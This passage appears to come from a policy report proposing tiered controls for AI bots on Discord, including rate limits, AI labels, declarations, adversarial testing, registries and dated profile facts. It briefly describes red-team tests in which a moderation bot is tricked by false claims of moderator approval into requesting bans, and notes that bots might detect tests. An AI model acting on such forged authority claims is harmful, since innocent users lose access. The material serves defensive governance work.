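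Lower rate limits for new bots would reduce the damage from mistaken actions that nobody confirms. Suppose a new moderation bot may delete 20 messages in a burst and then one more each minute. If it goes wrong and nobody notices for 20 minutes, it can delete at most 40 messages. The bot would also be too slow to stop an attack of 500 spam messages, so managers would need a way to lift the limit for an hour. Discord could set such limits without changing its terms, because its policy lets it cap a bot's requests or number of users at its sole discretion.

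The AI label is only partly a built-in control, because Discord can label every bot but doesn't know whether a model or a script writes the replies. It could label every bot "may use AI" unless the developer declares that the bot doesn't. If a developer skipped the question, the bot would still get the label, and users could report a bot declared as a script if it was plainly holding a conversation.

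### Checks from outside

A platform can check whether a bot's owner is reachable by writing to them and waiting for an answer. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023), a study of three sites where people share AI models or code, shows why it should. One of the sites, Hugging Face, let developers require contact details from anyone who wanted to download a model, but it didn't verify the details. Gorwa and Veale suggest that such a step may be more "friction theatre" than a real barrier to abuse.

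A reply shows that someone is reading the messages, which is enough for most purposes even though it doesn't reveal who they are. If a bot is deleting the wrong messages, the server's managers need someone who can fix it quickly more than they need proof of that person's identity.

Adversarial testing means trying to make a bot misbehave, for example by telling it that a moderator has approved a ban when none has. Finding a fault that appears in 1% of attempts takes about 300 attempts, as calculated earlier. The platform would have to make them from ordinary-looking accounts in new servers so that the bot couldn't recognise the test.

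The platform should run the safety test itself. It would be unreasonable to demand a test report from a hobbyist when most large companies don't publish one. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that 25 of its 30 prominent agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about outside testing.

### Requirements that depend on the developer's word

A platform can't confirm which model a bot uses or what its tools do, but having developers declare both is still useful. If researchers find a serious flaw in one model, Discord could warn every developer who had declared that model. Discord could also remove a bot over a false declaration, without having to prove that the bot had caused harm.

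Discord already requires some of this disclosure. Under its *Developer Terms of Service* (2024), developers must have a privacy policy that fully describes how they share data with third parties. A developer whose bot sends messages to OpenAI or Anthropic should therefore be telling users so.

Incident reports have a similar weakness, because a developer may not notice an incident or may choose not to report it. Discord's terms require developers to report security breaches and unauthorised access to data, but an agent could ban 40 innocent people without causing either. Discord could extend the duty to harmful actions, and it would find some unreported cases in its own records. For example, if moderators reversed 40 of a bot's bans within an hour, the bot probably malfunctioned.

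Finding the cause requires records from the back end or the model's host. Vertex AI, Google's service for running models, logs prompts and replies for 60 days when customers use certain models, including Claude Fable (*Beyond Training*, 2026). A hobbyist who runs an open-weight model at home may have no log at all.

Claims about a model's values or training are the weakest basis for a requirement. If Discord asked developers to confirm that their models were honest or trained to put users' safety first, a hobbyist who rents a model through an API would have no way to know, having had no part in its training. Discord couldn't check the answer either. Even specialists would struggle. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that it may be difficult to put useful limits on how likely an agent is to ever break a safety rule.

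Platforms have written vague rules of this kind before. *Not all who are bots are evil* (Makhortykh, Urman et al., 2022) compared how nine platforms, including Discord, Telegram, Slack and WhatsApp, governed automated accounts in 2020 and 2021. It distinguished written policies from the procedures and technical limits that put them into effect, and from developers' informal habits. Twitter told developers that bots should be helpful but had no measure of helpfulness. Wikipedia also wanted bots to be useful, and it used a trial period to test whether they were.

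The comparison relies on documents and is now several years old, so it can't show how well the platforms enforced their rules or what all nine do today. But Wikipedia's approach suggests that a requirement about values can be improved by replacing it with one about behaviour. For example, Discord could test whether a moderation bot ever bans someone on an ordinary member's orders, rather than ask whether the bot is trustworthy.

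### What Discord asks about AI now

Discord's form for access to sensitive data has only one question about AI, which is about training models on users' messages, according to MEE6's guide and Modmail's *Intents Review Process*, a guide for people who run a support-ticket bot. Discord doesn't ask which model a bot uses, what tools it has or whether it can act without a person's approval. The developer certifies at the end of the form that the answers are accurate.

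The Developer Policy has a matching rule against training AI models on message content without Discord's permission. Some of its other rules, such as the ban on bots that help people create non-consensual pornography, apply to AI bots without mentioning AI.

These questions fit the purpose of the review, which Discord says focuses on whether an app still uses the data and needs it for its stated purpose. Red's *About (privileged) intents and public bots*, a guide for people who run the open-source bot Red, warns that "Because Red needs them" is a very bad reason to give, and that merely mentioning Red seemed to guarantee rejection. This advice dates from about 2022 and concerns how well applicants explained their features, not how safely their bots behaved.

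Discord's terms already give it most of the powers it would need to require more of developers. It can audit them, demand written assurances, and require a review when a bot reaches a certain size. Once a bot has passed a review, its developer may not materially change what the bot does without a new review.

### A scheme graded by reach

The following scheme is a proposal, and Discord hasn't announced anything like it. Built-in controls don't take up reviewers' time, so they would apply to every bot from its first user, giving users of small bots some protection. Questions and tests would come later, as a bot reached more people.

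Suppose a hobbyist writes an AI moderation bot for a board-game club with 50 members. The bot reads every message, hides scam links and recommends bans.

| Users | What Discord asks today | What the proposal would add |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Registration, and a switch for reading all messages | AI tick box, managers' consent to full reading, pause button, confirmation of bans, lower speed limit |
| 1,000 | Nothing more | A reply to a test message, and a declaration of the model and tools |
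| 5,000 | Nothing more | An automated adversarial test |
| 10,000 | An application for access to message content | Questions about AI and past incidents, and a person to read the test results |
| 12,000, a year later | A new application | An updated declaration, and a new test if the model or tools have changed |

At 50 users, the hobbyist ticks the AI box, and the club's managers agree to let the bot read everything. He doesn't have to do anything for the other controls. If the bot wrongly recommends banning the treasurer, a moderator rejects the recommendation.

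Other clubs install the bot, and when it reaches 1,000 users, Discord writes to its developer. He has 14 days to fill in a short declaration. He names the model, says that the bot can search the web, and confirms that it can't send email. If he didn't reply, Discord would stop the bot from joining new servers but leave it running in the servers it had already joined.

When the bot reaches 5,000 users, Discord sends it 1,000 test messages over a weekend. Most are harmless chat or scam links, but 300 are tricks. In 12 of those 300 cases (4%), the bot asks Discord to ban someone because an ordinary member claimed to be a moderator. The hobbyist discovers that he had let the model judge who was a moderator. He changes the program to check each person's role, and in a second test none of the 300 tricks works. Discord can then be 95% confident that tricks of this kind succeed less than about 1%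 of the time.

The bot's developer pays the model provider for each reply, including replies to test messages. At the prices given earlier for the homework bot, 1,000 exchanges cost from 45 cents to $18, depending on the model, and Discord could refund the developer for the test messages.

Under the current rules, the hobbyist has to apply for continued access to message content when his bot reaches 10,000 users, and would also have to show an ID if it passed 100 servers. The application form would also ask about his model, his tools and any incidents, and a reviewer would compare his answers with the test results. If the bot has done well, Discord could let moderators switch off confirmation for short bans. A year later, the bot has 12,000 users and he has switched to a cheaper model, so he updates the declaration and the bot is tested again.

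The number of people who use a bot is a poor measure of what it can do, as developers have told Discord, so some controls should depend on the bot's permissions instead. A bot that can delete channels would need a moderator's confirmation even if it had only 50 users. Gorwa and Veale's work suggests why platforms should use their own records to decide when these controls apply. Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, had people review images from models that uploaders had marked as depicting a real person. Someone who planned to make abusive images could leave the mark off. Discord can count a bot's users and list its permissions without relying on the developer to report them.

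Directories could use the results instead of repeating the tests. If Discord published the date of a bot's last test and whether its owner still answered messages, Top.gg's volunteers could list only bots with a recent test and a responsive owner. The scheme would do little to stop an OpenClaw agent that serves one person from causing harm by email.

### Registries and agent identifiers

Several recent plans for registering AI agents use similar levels. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Werbach's plan, which is modeled on company law. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would also record its purpose, the party responsible for it, the data it can use and its degree of autonomy. In return, deployers would gain legal protections. Discord can't offer those, but it could reward developers with higher rate limits.

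China may build something broader. Its May guidelines propose exploring registration platforms where people could look up an agent's developer, capabilities and certifications. For everyday uses such as entertainment and office work, the guidelines rely on self-assessment, reporting and oversight by platforms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the guidelines as calling for a central registration platform, though the translated text only proposes to "explore" such platforms. The paper also reports that a Chinese standards committee has begun work on national standards for agents' identity codes.

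The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said in its November update that it was too early to judge whether agent identity schemes would be practical at scale. *AI Identity* (2026) found that no technical standard covers the whole process by which people delegate tasks to agents.

Verifying an agent's ID is easier on a single chat platform. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for trusting an ID: nobody altered it in transit, its stated author really wrote it, it belongs to the agent in question, and the reader trusts the author. Discord already largely meets the first three because it checks the bot's token and attaches the account's name to each message itself, although someone with a stolen token could still post as the bot. Discord can't ensure that the developer's statements about the bot are true.

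A registry shared by Discord and Telegram could also keep developers banned on one platform from starting again on the other. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, in which services might admit AI systems without IDs but slow them down. Lower speed limits for new bots likewise restrict them without excluding them.

### Would reviewers cope?

Adding questions to verification would give Discord's reviewers more to read, and Discord has struggled with queues before. When it introduced verification in 2020, it asked developers to be mindful of the influx of requests and promised to work towards faster decisions later.

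The extra work depends on how many bots have over 10,000 users, a number Discord doesn't publish. If there were 20,000 such bots and each took a reviewer 15 more minutes a year, the total would be 5,000 hours, or about three full-time jobs. Discord could afford that, but a volunteer directory could not. Popular sites can also lack the staff for such work. Gorwa and Veale reported that Civitai had fewer than ten employees while drawing an estimated 25 to 30 million visits a month.

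Automated testing at 5,000 users would be the larger technical task, since Discord would have to write tests for music bots and games as well as moderation bots. It could start with bots that can ban people or delete things, and exempt those that only tell jokes. Bots waiting for a test could keep running under the lower speed limit.

### When a badge misleads

People may take any official mark to mean that a bot is safe. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. The paper cites evidence from 2009 that sites with the company's seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

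A voluntary badge can have this effect if dishonest developers want it more than honest ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 bots are harmful, and that 80% of harmful bots' developers apply for a badge but only 40% of the others do. The share of harmful bots in each group then depends on how many harmful applicants the check catches:

| Harmful applicants caught | Harmful bots among those with a badge | Harmful bots among those without |
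|---|---|---|
| None | 80 of 440 (18%) | 20 of 560 (4%) |
| Half | 40 of 400 (10%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| 90% | 8 of 368 (2%) | 92 of 632 (15%) |

Even if the check catches half of the harmful applicants, the badge is useless because bots with the badge are as risky as bots without it. The proposal avoids part of the problem by requiring every bot above a given size to take the test, so the developers of those bots don't choose whether to apply.

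Discord should also avoid a general mark such as "safe AI". A bot's profile could instead give dated facts, such as that the owner last answered a message in October, or that the bot resisted all 300 attempts to trick it in a test. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* similarly recommends that certificates contain only claims that someone can feasibly establish. Many users will ignore these details, but they won't mistake them for a guarantee. The developer's own statements should appear under a separate heading such as "not checked by Discord". Discord's terms already let it remove a bot's badge and warn users if the bot later fails a test.

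### Would hobbyists leave?

The additions would take the hobbyist perhaps four hours in the bot's first year, mostly spent fixing problems the test found. Someone who writes a bot for 50 friends would spend a few minutes on them. Developers who run copies of somebody else's software would need even less time if the supplier answered the technical questions once for all of them. MEE6 and Modmail nearly do this now by suggesting answers.

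Loss of privacy may drive away more people than the paperwork. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which describes a Chinese identity system, notes that people who run agents have good reason not to reveal their legal identity to every platform. In that system, a person proves their identity once and then links each agent to it. Discord and Telegram could accept a credential from a similar system to confirm that a real person was responsible without learning who it was. Somebody would still have to store the identity documents securely.

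Unexplained refusals give developers another reason to leave. Makhortykh and colleagues found that platforms revealed little about how they chose penalties, and that only Telegram and Wikipedia said human moderators made the decision. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, gave developers 72 hours to explain what their bots had done. Discord could allow a similar period for faults that aren't causing serious harm, and pause the bot in the meantime.

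Clear conditions could even protect small developers. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic model of how platforms treat users' agents, presents certification as a rule that can stop a platform from excluding agents arbitrarily. For that to help a hobbyist, Discord would have to promise access to any bot that met the published conditions, but its current terms let it end a developer's access at its convenience, with notice.
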